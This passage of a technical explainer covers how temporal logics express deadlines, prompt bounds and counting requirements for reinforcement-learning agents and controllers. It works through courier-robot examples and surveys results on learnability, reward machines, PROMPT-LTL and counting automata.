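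If the clocks show whole numbers, their values become part of the state. The number of values stays finite because once a clock passes the largest number in the machine's conditions, its exact value no longer affects whether any condition holds. If that number is 14, a clock needs only the values 0 to 14 and "more than 14".

The larger state space needn't slow learning in proportion. A courier's movement along a corridor doesn't depend on its countdown, so a real move made with two steps left also shows what the same move would do with three steps left. Roy and colleagues use this to generate extra training data with other clock values and waiting times, which consistently leads to higher returns.

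### A violation with a date

Bounded response is a safety property on traces made of steps. If a request at step i has no delivery by step i + k, the violation occurs at step i + k, and nothing that happens later can repair it. The courier that fell down the lift shaft never violated F d, but with a deadline its log will contain a violation at most k steps after the next request.

In the log of the three couriers, the requests made at steps 0, 10 and 50 waited 1, 10 and 100 steps respectively for a response, and the request made at step 200 was still open at step 1,000.

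| Deadline k | First violation in the log |
|---|---|
| 5 | step 15 (the request at step 10) |
| 50 | step 100 (the request at step 50) |
| 100 | step 300 (the request at step 200) |
| 1,000 | none yet; step 1,200 at the earliest |

With k = 1,000, the merely late robot always meets the deadline and can also be distinguished from the other two in longer logs. The robot that never delivers again violates the formula at step 1,200, and the ever-slower robot violates it 1,000 steps after its next request.

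Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, argues that response within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety because time keeps moving. Counting steps guarantees that every deadline eventually passes, but using real-valued time stamps does not. Suppose a request comes at time 0 with a deadline of 1 second, and the log then records idle moments at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 seconds and so on forever. The delivery never comes, but the log never reaches the deadline, so no finite part of it contains a violation. Logics for real time usually exclude such traces. In practice, a monitor can similarly fail to detect a missed deadline if its clock stops when the robot does.

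### What an agent can learn from finitely many samples

A deadline also affects whether an agent can learn its task with any guarantee. A common standard is "probably approximately correct" learning, in which the designer picks a tolerated error ε and a tolerated chance of failure δ. In every environment, the algorithm must find, with probability at least 1 − δ, a policy whose probability of satisfying the specification is within ε of the best possible. The number of sampled transitions it needs may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

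Yang and colleagues prove that an LTL objective is learnable in this sense if and only if it has a finite horizon, meaning that for some number H, the first H steps of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies the formula. F≤k d has such a horizon, but F d doesn't.

The argument for the negative half uses an agent in a state g with two actions. One action leads to the goal h with probability p, the other leads to a dead end with probability p, and both otherwise leave the agent in g. The agent doesn't know which action is which.

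1. Under F h, always taking the right action succeeds with probability 1, however small p is, and always taking the wrong one succeeds with probability 0.
2. Until the agent has seen some transition out of g, its samples say nothing about which action is right, so it can only guess.
3. The probability of seeing no such transition in N samples is (1 − p)ᴺ, and a guess is wrong half the time.
4. To keep the chance of failure at or below δ, the agent therefore needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples.

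As p approaches 0, this number grows without limit. The agent doesn't know p, so it can never tell whether it has sampled enough.

With the deadline F≤10 h, the agent has only ten chances to leave g. The right action succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is about 10p for small p, so a wrong guess lowers the probability of success by at most that amount.

| p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 | Cost of the wrong action under F h | Cost under F≤10 h |
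|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 | 1 | 0.096 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 1 | 0.00996 |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | 1 | 0.00001 |

If the designer tolerates an error of 0.01, the agent can ignore any p up to 0.001, because even the wrong action is then within that tolerance. For every larger p, 1,609 samples suffice in this example. The rare transition is still as hard to discover as it was without the tolerance.

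To prove the positive half of the theorem, Yang and colleagues convert any finite-horizon formula into an ordinary finite-horizon reward problem, for which a suitable learning algorithm already exists. However, the number of samples may depend on the formula, and therefore on k. With a deadline of a million steps, the agent in the example could ignore p only up to about 0.00000001, and it would need about 161 million samples. This deadline is learnable under the theorem, but an engineer with a budget of a million samples would find it no easier than "eventually".

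Experiments also showed the dependence on p. Yang and colleagues ran several existing LTL learning algorithms on problems that included the two-action example, with p ranging from 0.1 down to 0.001. For each value of p, they measured how many samples an algorithm needed to find a policy within 0.1 of the best in 90% of runs. The number rose steeply as p fell.

Designers can also avoid the negative result if they know more about the environment. For example, if they know a lower bound on the transition probabilities, they can calculate how many samples are enough.

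Bounded response is still unlearnable, even though each request has a deadline. A courier can answer every request for a million steps and miss the next one, so observing finitely many steps of a trace can't establish that it satisfies G(r → F≤k d). Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, prove separately that no algorithm can give this kind of guarantee for safety specifications in general. Suppose one of two charging routines has a probability p > 0 of ruining the courier's battery each time it is used. However small p is, a courier that uses this routine forever will almost surely break down and then miss a deadline.

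The designer therefore has to bound "always" as well. The formula G≤H(r → F≤k d) covers only requests that arrive by step H, so it can be checked using the trace up to step H + k. Ending a training episode at step H also sets a bound, but the episode then ends before the deadlines for the last requests. With H = 200 and k = 3, a request at step 199 has until step 202, so the designer must either run the episode for three more steps or decide how to score requests that are still open when it ends.

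### Experiments with clocks and reward machines in 2026

In *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots on MITL tasks. In a 5 × 5 grid, the robot had to visit cell a between steps 5 and 10 and then cell b between steps 15 and 20. Its moves went in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and sideways otherwise. A timed automaton gave a reward of 100 for a visit within the permitted interval. After an early or late visit, it moved to a sink state with no further reward. The robot learned to make both visits in time. When each move carried a penalty of 5 points, it took more direct routes and still made both visits in time.

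In a 10 × 10 grid, the robot saw its true position only 90% of the time, and the intervals were steps 10 to 15 and 25 to 30. It succeeded in about 90% of trials. Wang and colleagues don't compare these results with another learning method, so it's hard to tell from the success rate how much the automaton helped. In a third task, set in an office, the intervals had no upper limit, so the robot had earliest times but no deadlines.

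The formula for the first task also differs from what the robot had to do. Wang and colleagues write the requirement for a as G F[5,10] a, which by their definition applies afresh at every step, so any six consecutive steps from step 5 onwards must include a visit to a. The automaton instead measured fixed intervals on one global clock, which Wang and colleagues name as a limitation of their method. The success rate therefore applies to the automaton's task, and a designer who starts from a formula needs to check that the automaton matches it.

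Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, tested a deadline that restarts with each new event. They used five simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to moving a robotic hand, and applied the same specification to one position coordinate x in each. The agent had to reach x > 3 and later x < −3, while keeping x between −6 and 6. The full version of the task added a bounded response, which required the agent to return to between −2 and 2 within 30 steps after any visit to either target region.

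The reward machine keeps a list of clocks, which becomes part of the agent's state. Each new obligation creates a copy of the automaton with its own clock. The reward at each step depends on the share of these copies in accepting states. While an obligation is open, its copy is not in an accepting state, so the agent receives less reward until it returns to the centre.

The comparison agents had to work out the timing from past observations. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 values of x, and another used a recurrent neural network as memory. All agents trained with the same learning algorithm for 400,000 steps, in episodes of up to 500 steps, with five random seeds.

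Without the 30-step deadline, the agents with reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 and beat the comparison agents in four of the five tasks. With the deadline, the comparison agents did much worse, while the agents with reward machines still reached optimal or nearly optimal satisfaction rates. The comparison agents learned from STL robustness scores, so they differed in reward as well as memory, and part of this gap may come from the rewards.

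The list of clocks held up to 50 entries, and the machine discarded any new obligation once the list was full. Bozkurt and colleagues call this limited memory a fundamental limitation. But with true-or-false predicates, a single countdown with 32 states would have been enough for the tested formula, because its deadline interval starts at 0 and one return to the centre answers all earlier visits. The list is more useful for formulas whose intervals start above 0 or that contain nested timed operators.

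Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, use STL formulas as the events that move a reward machine from one state to the next. In one task, an agent had to fetch a key and then open a door in grids from 6 × 6 to 12 × 12. They trained the agent five times per grid size, with and without the reward machine.

| Grid | Mean reward with the machine | Mean reward without it | Mean episode length with the machine | Mean episode length without it |
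|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 12 | 12 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 25 | 182 |
| 12 × 12 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 27 | 926 |

In the largest grid, the averages without the machine are consistent with one run learning the task and four never learning it. These averages are noisy because each covers only five runs. For example, the agent without the machine averaged 0.18 in the 6 × 6 grid, far below its score in the larger 7 × 7 grid. The gain probably comes mainly from splitting the task into two stages, although the formulas for the key and the door also contain time bounds.

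A time bound clearly matters in the second task. A cart with a pole on it had to reach a region on the left, then move to a region on the right and stay there. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching the left region, and 10 in the right region. Rewards for waiting can make delay worthwhile, and some trained agents stayed on the left, collecting 2 points per step and ending with about 800.

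Gómez Ruiz and colleagues then added a formula that ends the episode if the cart stays on the left for 300 steps in a row, starting between steps 100 and 200. To avoid this, the cart has to satisfy the bounded response G[100,200] F[0,300] (x ≥ 0). With this addition, all ten training runs eventually reached about 3,000 points. The formula got rid of the waiting policy even though it can't end an episode before step 400 of 500.

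### The objection to mandatory time bounds

Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, argue that a specification language for robots should allow time bounds but not require them. They criticize the form of STL that requires a bound on every temporal operator. To specify that a robot should put a beer in the fridge, for example, the designer would have to say how long it may take to open the door, place the bottle on a shelf and close the door. People rarely have firm views on such numbers. If a time limit is too short for the robot's motors to meet, the robot may find no satisfying policy, even though it could do the job.

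A deadline shorter than the fastest possible completion is a serious problem for a learning agent. Every policy then has a satisfaction probability of 0, so the objective gives the agent no reason to prefer one that almost succeeds. Li and colleagues propose a logic in which "eventually" means "before the trajectory ends", and they use a robustness score as the reward.

That proposal moves the deadline to the end of the episode. In their simulated robot-arm experiments, episodes lasted 200 steps in one task and 500 in the other, so the arm still had a time limit. Later versions of STL, including the one Bozkurt and colleagues use, also allow intervals with no upper bound. The objection therefore applies mainly to setting a separate deadline for every subtask.

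Suppose the fridge job has three stages with a limit of 10 steps each, and the robot needs 15 steps to open the door but only 5 for each of the other stages. The robot fails the specification, although its total of 25 steps would meet a single 30-step limit for the whole job. Separate limits don't necessarily make the automaton larger, though. Three stages with their own 10-step countdowns take about 30 states in total, whereas a single 30-step countdown combined with a record of the current stage can take up to 90. Separate limits add complexity mostly because three numbers have to be chosen well instead of one.

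One overall limit is also enough for the learnability theorem, which only requires that the formula be decided within some finite horizon. A designer who isn't sure of the robot's speed can set a generous limit, though learning will then take more samples. The designer can also require that waiting time have some fixed bound without specifying the number, but then no finite log can show a violation.

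## Requiring some deadline without naming it

A designer may want every request answered within some fixed time but have no good number to specify. Kupferman and colleagues give three reasons. The right bound may depend on a system that nobody has built yet, it may change when the system changes, and a very large bound produces a very large automaton. The time a bound allows also depends on the length of a step. If an engineer speeds up the courier's control loop from one step per second to ten, the deadline in F≤30 d shrinks from 30 seconds to 3.

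A specification can instead require that some fixed bound exist without stating its size. According to *Finitary Winning in omega-Regular Games* (2009), this keeps two strengths of plain "eventually", because the requirement doesn't depend on how finely the model divides time and contains no complicated time bounds.

### Finitary fairness

Alur and Henzinger (1998), in *Finitary Fairness*, proposed such a requirement for concurrent programs. Suppose two processes, l and r, share a processor, and a scheduler decides which of them runs next. Under the ordinary definition, a schedule is fair if both processes run infinitely often. This schedule is fair:

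l r l l r l l l r l l l l r …

Process r gets infinitely many turns, but it waits 1 turn before its first, 2 before its second, 3 before its third, and so on. Alur and Henzinger call a schedule k-bounded if neither process ever runs more than k times in a row, and bounded if it is k-bounded for some k. Strict alternation is 1-bounded. The schedule above isn't bounded, because for any k, process l at some point runs k + 1 times in a row. Finitary fairness allows only bounded schedules.

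Requiring some deadline excludes no fair scheduler that has finitely many internal states and uses no randomness, because every such scheduler is bounded. Suppose one has k states. If it could run l for k + 1 turns in a row, it would return to an earlier state within that stretch. It could then repeat the same loop forever and never run r again, so it wouldn't be fair.

Separate processors lead to the same condition if their speeds have fixed limits. Suppose each move of l takes between 1 and 3 seconds and each move of r takes between 2 and 10. Then l can't make 11 moves while r makes one, and r can't make 3 while l makes one, so k = 11 works. The value of k depends on the limits, but some k always works.

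An unknown bound can make a problem solvable. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that under ordinary fairness, no algorithm can guarantee that the processes of an asynchronous distributed system will agree on a common value if one of them may fail. Alur and Henzinger give a solution under finitary fairness that tolerates any number of failures. A process that doesn't know the bound can lengthen its time-out after each false alarm until it exceeds the bound, whereas delays without a bound can outgrow every time-out.

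Finitary fairness is still a liveness property. Any finite schedule can continue with strict alternation, which makes the whole schedule bounded, so no finite log violates the requirement.

### The prompt-eventually operator

Kupferman and colleagues added the same idea to LTL in a logic called PROMPT-LTL, which has a prompt-eventually operator, Fₚ. For a given k, Fₚ d means the same as F≤k d. A system satisfies a formula with Fₚ if there is a single k for which all its runs satisfy the formula. The prompt version of the courier's task is G(r → Fₚ d).

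A weaker requirement would let each run have its own bound. *Promptness and Fairness in Muller LTL Formulas* (Busatto-Gaston, Oualhadj and colleagues, 2024) calls this the "weak" reading of promptness and the original requirement the "strong" reading.

| Requirement | What the limit on waiting may depend on |
|---|---|
| G(r → F d) | the run and the request |
| G(r → Fₚ d), weak reading | the run |
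| G(r → Fₚ d), strong reading | only the system |
| G(r → F≤k d) | nothing, because the specification states it |

A three-state system from Kupferman and colleagues shows how the two readings differ. Let q mean "the robot is available".

- In state 1, q holds. The system may stay there or move to state 2.
- In state 2, q doesn't hold, perhaps because the robot is restarting. The system moves to state 3 at the next step.
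- In state 3, q holds, and the system stays there forever.

The formula F G q requires the robot to be available at every step from some point on. A run that spends its first m steps in state 1 is in state 2 at step m and in state 3 from step m + 1, so G q first holds at step m + 1. A run that never leaves state 1 satisfies G q from the start, so every run satisfies F G q.

The bound k = 100 fails because the run that spends 100 steps in state 1 has to wait until step 101. Every other k fails for the same reason, so the system doesn't satisfy Fₚ G q.

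Each of these runs looks fine by itself, since a run that fulfils a single obligation has done so within some number of steps. The problem appears only when one compares all the runs, which is why Kupferman and colleagues define promptness for a whole system. It follows that no list of acceptable traces can capture Fₚ G q. Any list that admitted every run of every prompt system would also admit every run of this one. (A single run can still violate G(r → Fₚ d), because it may contain infinitely many requests with ever longer waits.)

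For a plain delivery, the distinction disappears, because if all runs of a system with n states satisfy F d, they all deliver within n steps. If the system could go n steps without delivering, it would either have no delivering state or revisit a state on the way, and in both cases it could go on forever without delivering. This argument fails for F G q because a run that repeats the loop in state 1 forever still satisfies the formula, so the formula doesn't limit the number of repetitions.

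### Colouring a trace in blocks

Trying the bounds k = 1, 2, 3 and so on would never show that no bound works. Kupferman and colleagues avoid this search with their alternating-colour technique, which turns a prompt requirement into an ordinary LTL formula.

1. Add a new proposition that colours every step either green or red. A block is a stretch of steps with the same colour, bordered by colour changes.
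2. Require the colour to change infinitely often, so that every block is finite.
3. Replace Fₚ d with the requirement that d occur in the current block, in the next block or at the first step after that. At a green step, this is the formula green U (red U d), and at a red step the colours are swapped.
4. Use the finite number of states to show that the blocks have a maximum length.

Suppose each block lasts three steps, so that steps 0 to 2 are green, 3 to 5 red and 6 to 8 green again.

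| Request at step | Last step at which a delivery counts | Longest permitted wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |

A courier that always delivers within three steps passes this test wherever its requests fall, and any courier that passes always delivers within six steps. In general, if every block has at least k steps, any trace that meets the bound k also meets the coloured requirement. If every block has at most k steps, any trace that meets the coloured requirement also meets the bound 2k.

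The first three steps don't yet exclude the ever-slower courier. Its blocks could grow along with its waits, and every delivery would still arrive within two blocks.

### Deriving the bound 2n + 2

If a controller with n states chooses both the courier's actions and the colours, and satisfies the coloured formula no matter which requests arrive, then n limits the length of a block.

1. Suppose some block lasts more than n + 1 steps.
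2. The controller has only n states, so it is in the same state at two different steps of that block.
3. If the environment keeps repeating the inputs that came between those two steps, the controller goes round the same loop forever and the colour never changes again.
4. That violates the requirement that the colour change infinitely often, so no block lasts more than n + 1 steps.
5. Every delivery comes within two blocks, so no request waits more than 2(n + 1) = 2n + 2 steps.

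A controller with 10 states therefore answers every request within 22 steps. The number n includes any states the controller uses only to choose colours. A stricter count in step 2 would limit blocks to n steps, but the proof works without it.

Conversely, if a controller meets some bound k, adding a counter that switches the colour every k steps makes it satisfy the coloured formula. So a controller for the prompt formula exists exactly when one exists for the coloured formula.

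Simply replacing Fₚ with F would give wrong answers. Suppose a courier must keep its warning light on while anyone is in the corridor, switch it off at the first step when the corridor is empty, and eventually leave it on for good. With F this is easy, since the courier can leave the light on at every other step. With Fₚ it is impossible, because the people in the corridor decide when it first empties and can outlast any bound. (Kupferman and colleagues give a more formal version of this example.)

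To check an existing system, the checker looks for a run that fails the coloured requirement and also revisits some state within every block. Repeating those loops stretches the blocks beyond any k, so one such run shows that no bound works. In the robot example, these are the loops in states 1 and 3.

### What the unnamed bound costs

In the worst case, the new operator makes neither task harder than it is for LTL.

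| Question | LTL | PROMPT-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Does this system satisfy the formula? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Can some controller satisfy it against every environment? | 2EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |

PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. 2EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in doubly exponential time, roughly 2 to the power 2ⁿ for an input of size n. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Checking a system takes time exponential in the length of the formula but only linear in the size of the system.

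*Finitary Winning in omega-Regular Games* reports a case where requiring an unnamed bound even helps. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the finitary version of parity games, while no such algorithm was known for ordinary parity games when the paper appeared.

*Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) also applies the colouring to controllers made of several components. Klein and Zimmermann's *Prompt Delay* (2016) applies it to controllers that may see some future input before they act. That problem is complete for triply exponential time, as is its LTL version, so the extra complexity comes from the lookahead.

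### Random delays break every bound

Fₚ can be too strict for an agent that acts at random or works in an unpredictable environment. The courier from the earlier example delivers at each step with probability 0.01. If a new request follows each delivery, requests wait about 100 steps on average, and only about one in 23,000 waits more than 1,000. But whatever the bound, some wait will almost surely exceed it over infinitely many requests. The courier therefore satisfies G(r → F d) with probability 1 and G(r → Fₚ d) with probability 0. Alur and Henzinger make the same point about a scheduler that tosses a fair coin at every step.

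Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove a related result for formulas built from G Fₚ, which requires an event to keep recurring with bounded gaps. A randomly moving system satisfies such a formula with probability 1 only if every run satisfies it, because any violation of a given bound happens within a finite stretch of some run, and every possible finite stretch has a positive probability. For ordinary G F formulas, by contrast, one can often ignore unlikely runs.

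A robot whose moves sometimes fail may therefore have no policy that satisfies a prompt requirement, even if it nearly always arrives quickly. The objective then can't guide learning, just as a deadline too short to meet can't. A limit on the average wait would probably suit such a robot better.

Busatto-Gaston and colleagues also consider the requirement too strict for systems with a start-up phase. Suppose a system shows signal A for any length of time and then switches to signal B forever. Each run has its own bound within which A or B keeps recurring, but no single bound covers all the runs. They propose placing an ordinary F in front of the prompt requirement, so that the bound only has to hold from some point on. This allows start-up phases of any length, so it sets no deadline for the end of start-up. It doesn't help with the random courier, whose long waits keep recurring.

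### A constant delay of a million steps

Promptness excludes the courier that earned income by waiting and made each gap between deliveries ten times longer than the last. Under G Fₚ d the gaps must have a limit, but the limit can be any number. A constant gap of a million steps satisfies the requirement, and a longer gap always earns more, so a best policy no longer exists. The limit would be whatever gap the courier had reached when training stopped.

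For a deterministic agent in a finite environment, the prompt version of the response requirement may add nothing. A real computer has finitely many states, so by the looping argument, an agent that answers every request on every run already has some bound on its response time. But a controller with 32 bits of memory has about 4.3 billion states, so a bound of 2n + 2 steps is about 8.6 billion steps, or 272 years at one step per second. A formula can also force long waits by itself. Kupferman and colleagues describe a formula that makes the system count in binary up to 2ᵏ − 1, though its length grows only in proportion to k. For 20 bits, the count is over a million.

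When a tool builds the controller, the tool's search method can determine the bound. In *Approximating Optimal Bounds in Prompt-LTL Realizability in Doubly-exponential Time* (2015), Tentrup, Weinert and Zimmermann generated controllers that grant requests for six resources, one at a time, with prompt service required for two of them.

| States in the controller | Bound on waiting for the two priority resources |
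|---|---|
| 6 | 6 steps |
| 8 | 4 steps |
| 12 | 2 steps |

All three controllers satisfy the same specification. A tool that looks for the smallest controller returns the one with the longest waits, unless the user also asks it to minimise the bound. The trade-off between controller size and waiting time can be far steeper. Tentrup and colleagues show that for some formulas, a one-state controller is enough if the wait may be exponential in the size of the formula, while a wait of zero requires doubly exponentially many states.

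Tokio, a widely used library for running many tasks concurrently in the programming language Rust, also makes this kind of promise. Its documentation guarantees that a task that is ready to run will be scheduled within MAX_DELAY time units, provided that the number of tasks is limited and each task hands back control within a limited time. Users may choose those two limits, but the library controls MAX_DELAY, and the documentation gives no value for it. The documentation also describes the current scheduling rules, such as taking up to 31 tasks in a row from one queue before checking another, and warns that they may change. A program that needs only some bound on the delay will still work after such a change, but one that relies on a 5-millisecond delay measured last year might not, even though the guarantee still holds.

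## Requiring at least n items or events

A minimum count requires an event to happen at least n times. A deadline limits only how long the courier may take, so with fifty requests open, the courier can meet every deadline in G(r → F≤k d) by making a single delivery.

### "At least three times" in LTL

LTL has no numbers, but nested operators can count. *Specification Patterns for Robotic Missions* (2019), a catalogue of 22 common requirements for robots, includes a formula for this purpose. For three deliveries, with ∧ for "and", it is

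F(d ∧ X F(d ∧ X F d)).

The courier must deliver at some step, again at a later step, and a third time after that. The X operators are essential because F includes the current step. Without them, one delivery would satisfy all three parts, and the formula would be equivalent to F d.

This formula sets no deadline. A courier that delivers at steps 0 and 1 and then waits has only F d left to fulfil, and no finite wait violates it. The courier could also put off all three deliveries, because three deliveries can still follow any finite trace.

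Simply replacing each F with F≤10 gives the wrong deadline, because the ten steps start again after each delivery. Deliveries at steps 10, 21 and 32 would satisfy the new formula. To require all of them by step 10, the formula has to pass on the remaining time. Let D(n, k) mean "at least n deliveries from the current step to k steps later". Then

D(n, k) = (d ∧ X D(n − 1, k − 1)) ∨ X D(n, k − 1),

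where D(0, k) is always true, and D(n, k) is false if n is greater than k + 1, since too few steps remain.

An automaton for "n by step k" likewise tracks the number of deliveries and the number of steps, so it needs roughly (n + 1)(k + 1) states, or 44 for three deliveries by step 10. A designer can drop the impossible combinations and merge those where the outcome is already certain, which leaves n(k + 2 − n) + 2 states, or 29 in the same example. Even after this reduction, ten deliveries by step 1,000 take 9,922 states.

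### Four requirements that sound alike

"At least three" can refer to events in total, events in every window of time, different items, or agents acting at once. Suppose several robots share the courier's job, the parcels are numbered, and d holds at a step if any robot delivers any parcel then.

| Trace | Three deliveries in total | Three in every ten consecutive steps | Three different parcels | Three robots delivering at once |
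|---|---|---|---|---|
| One robot delivers parcel 1 at steps 0, 3 and 6, fetching it back in between, then stops | yes | no | no | no |
| One robot does the same at every third step forever | yes | yes | no | no |
| One robot delivers parcels 1, 2 and 3 together at step 0, then stops | no | no | yes | no |
| Three robots carry parcel 1 to its desk together at step 0, then stop | no | no | no | yes |

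The third trace fails the first requirement because the formula counts steps at which d holds, and there is only one. Most people would count three deliveries at that step.

The window requirement already contains a deadline. If every ten consecutive steps must include three deliveries, the courier can never idle for more than seven steps in a row, and any violation can be detected from a finite log. "Three per week" is ambiguous because it could mean any seven consecutive days or each calendar week. If the count instead restarts every ten steps, a courier can deliver at steps 0, 1 and 2 and then at 17, 18 and 19, with 14 idle steps in between.

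Checking every window takes more memory than checking a total. The automaton has to track how long ago each of the last three deliveries happened, which takes 120 states plus one for a violation. For ten deliveries in every 30 steps, it needs about 30 million states.

To require the delivery of three named parcels, a specification needs only the formula F d₁ ∧ F d₂ ∧ F d₃, where dᵢ means "a robot delivers parcel i". But the automaton needs a separate state for each set of parcels that may have arrived, which makes 2³ = 8 states for three parcels and over a million for twenty.

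### Counting operators

Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet (2010), in *Counting LTL*, add counts to the "until" operator and hence to "eventually". In their notation, #p is the number of steps at which p has held so far. For example, G(req₁ → F[#cs₂ ≤ 5] cs₁) requires that whenever process 1 requests a shared resource, it gets access before process 2 has used the resource for more than five steps. With ⊤ for a statement that is always true, #⊤ counts all steps, so three deliveries by step 10 become

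F[#d ≥ 3 ∧ #⊤ ≤ 11] ⊤.

The bound is 11 because steps 0 to 10 are eleven steps.

Laroussinie and colleagues prove that every such formula has an LTL equivalent, so the operator makes formulas shorter but can't express anything new. One of their examples requires a stretch in which a holds k times and b never does. Any LTL version needs at least k − 1 levels of nested temporal operators, while the counting version needs only the digits of k. However, checking a system against counting formulas is harder. The problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take memory exponential in the length of the formula, while for LTL it is PSPACE-complete.

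The constraints may add counts but not subtract them. Subtraction would let a designer require that deliveries never fall more than five behind requests (#r − #d ≤ 5), but it would also make the checking problem undecidable. Laroussinie, Meyer and Petonnet show in *Counting CTL* (2012) that for CTL, a logic about the branching paths open to a system, a constraint on a single difference between counts can be checked in polynomial time. They also show that combining several such constraints with "and" or "or" again makes the problem undecidable.

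Counting in real time adds expressive power. Ho, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *MightyPPL*, note that MITL can't express "p must occur at least twice within the next 10 time units". Hirshfeld and Rabinovich, in *Expressiveness of Metric modalities for continuous time*, show that there is a sequence of counting operators over continuous time in which no operator can be defined from the earlier ones.

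Madnani, Krishna and Pandya (2015), in *Metric Temporal Logic with Counting*, add an operator that requires p to hold at least n times within an interval, which can be written C≥n[a,b] p. They use it to specify the electronics of an exercise bicycle. From 120 to 180 seconds after exercise starts, the rider's heart must beat at least 90 times but fewer than 120, which is C≥90[120,180] pulse and not C≥120[120,180] pulse.

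A requirement for at least n events within an interval is easy to confuse with a requirement that the nth event fall within it. In *When Do You Start Counting?*, Ho and Madnani (2024) give a trace with events at times 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5. The third event falls between times 2 and 3, but it is the only event in that interval. They also disprove a published formula for reducing counts in later intervals to counts that start now, and prove that a more complicated reduction works.

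A related operator, the Pnueli modality, requires several events to occur in a given order within an interval. If the listed events are all the same, the operator counts occurrences of that event. Ho and colleagues use it to specify that, after each order, a delivery driver must pick up the food and then reach the customer within 15 minutes. Their tool translates such formulas into timed automata, which existing software can check.

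### Counting robots instead of steps

In search and rescue, it may matter how many robots are in an area, but not which ones. *Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) introduces cLTL+, a logic for such requirements. Its basic statement [φ, m] means that at least m robots satisfy the LTL formula φ.

The position of "eventually" determines whether the robots have to act together. Let a mean "the robot is at the desk".

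- F [a, 3] requires three robots to be at the desk at the same step.
- [F a, 3] requires three robots to visit the desk, each in its own time.

Three robots that visit one after another, at steps 1, 5 and 9, satisfy the second formula but not the first. One robot that visits three times satisfies neither.

Plain LTL can express both requirements, but it needs separate propositions for each robot and a clause for every possible group of m robots. With ten robots and m = 5, there are 252 such groups.

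Sahin and colleagues tested the logic on a simulated emergency in a 10 × 10 grid with ten robots. Each of two neighbourhoods had to hold at least five robots infinitely often and be empty infinitely often. No more than two robots could be on a fragile bridge at once, and every robot had to keep returning to a charging station. The planner turned these requirements into an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem.

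The first plan met all the requirements, but one neighbourhood held enough robots only at step 18. If a single robot had been one step late, the plan would have missed the required count. Sahin and colleagues then required the plan to tolerate robots up to two steps out of sync, and the new plan kept five robots in each neighbourhood for three steps. With the general-purpose method, the average planning time rose from 992 seconds to 34,222, or about nine and a half hours. A method designed for grids took 324 seconds.

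If all robots move alike and the specification only counts robots at the same moment, the planner can track how many robots are in each place rather than plan for each robot separately. Sahin and colleagues call this restricted logic cLTL. They compared the two methods on a different task.

| Robots | Planning time with totals per place | Planning time with separate robots |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.86 s | 2.64 s |
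| 50 | 8.99 s | 56.13 s |
| 500 | 12.72 s | no plan within 60 minutes |

The faster method doesn't distinguish between individual robots, so it can't handle [F a, 3] or produce plans that tolerate delays.

### Reward automata with counters

*Counting Reward Automata* (Bester, Rosman and colleagues, 2023) extends reward machines with counters. The machine has a finite set of control states and one or more counters that hold non-negative integers. Each transition depends on the control state, which propositions are true, and whether each counter is zero. It can change the counters by fixed amounts, and it outputs a reward.

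Because the machine can only test for zero, it has to count down. For three deliveries by step 10, it can work as follows.

1. Before the first step, the machine loads 3 into the "items" counter and 11 into the "steps" counter.
2. After every step it subtracts 1 from "steps", and if the courier delivered, it also subtracts 1 from "items".
3. If "items" is zero, it gives a reward of 1 and stops, so a fourth delivery earns nothing.
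4. If "steps" is zero and "items" isn't, it stops without a reward.

If the courier delivers at steps 1, 4 and 5, the machine stops after step 5 with 0 items and 5 steps left. It needs four control states (loading, working, done and failed). For ten deliveries by step 1,000, it needs the same four, while the plain automaton needs 9,922 states.

This makes the machine much easier to write and check, but the agent still has nearly as many combinations to learn as with the plain automaton, because its state has to include the counter values. Bester and colleagues speed up learning by treating each real move as if it had also happened at other counter values, much as Roy and colleagues did for clocks.

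An ordinary reward machine can count to a fixed n with n + 1 states. Bester and colleagues write that reward machines can't handle problems that involve counting visits to a state, and Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, also describe counting as beyond the ability of finite-state reward machines. These claims are true only if the count has no upper limit.

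A machine needs a counter when the required number depends on the run. With the fifty open requests, for example, it can add 1 for each request and subtract 1 for each delivery. The counter returns to zero only after the courier has made at least as many deliveries as requests. No finite automaton can do this if the backlog can grow without limit. In training, though, episodes have a maximum length, which also limits the backlog, so a very large reward machine without a counter would be enough.

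In one experiment, an agent on a grid had to observe the symbol A some number of times N, then B, then C, and then D exactly N times. One counting automaton covered every N, while the comparison methods needed a separate reward machine and a separate policy for each value. The counting method needed fewer samples over 40 trials, probably largely because it didn't have to start again for each N.

In a second task, the agent collected a random number of letters in an office, made one coffee for each recipient, and delivered everything. The counting automaton needed two counters and three non-terminal states regardless of the number of letters. The equivalent reward machine grew with the maximum number of letters, and agents that used it learned more slowly. In a third task, where the agent had to deliver exactly one letter, the counting method performed about as well as ordinary reward machines.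 So for a designer who already knows n and k, the main benefit of counters is probably a simpler specification.

### What counts as one item

All these methods count whatever the labelling function marks as an event. To make items countable, the specification must define where one item ends and the next begins, when two items are the same, how much an item must contain, and how long it must last.

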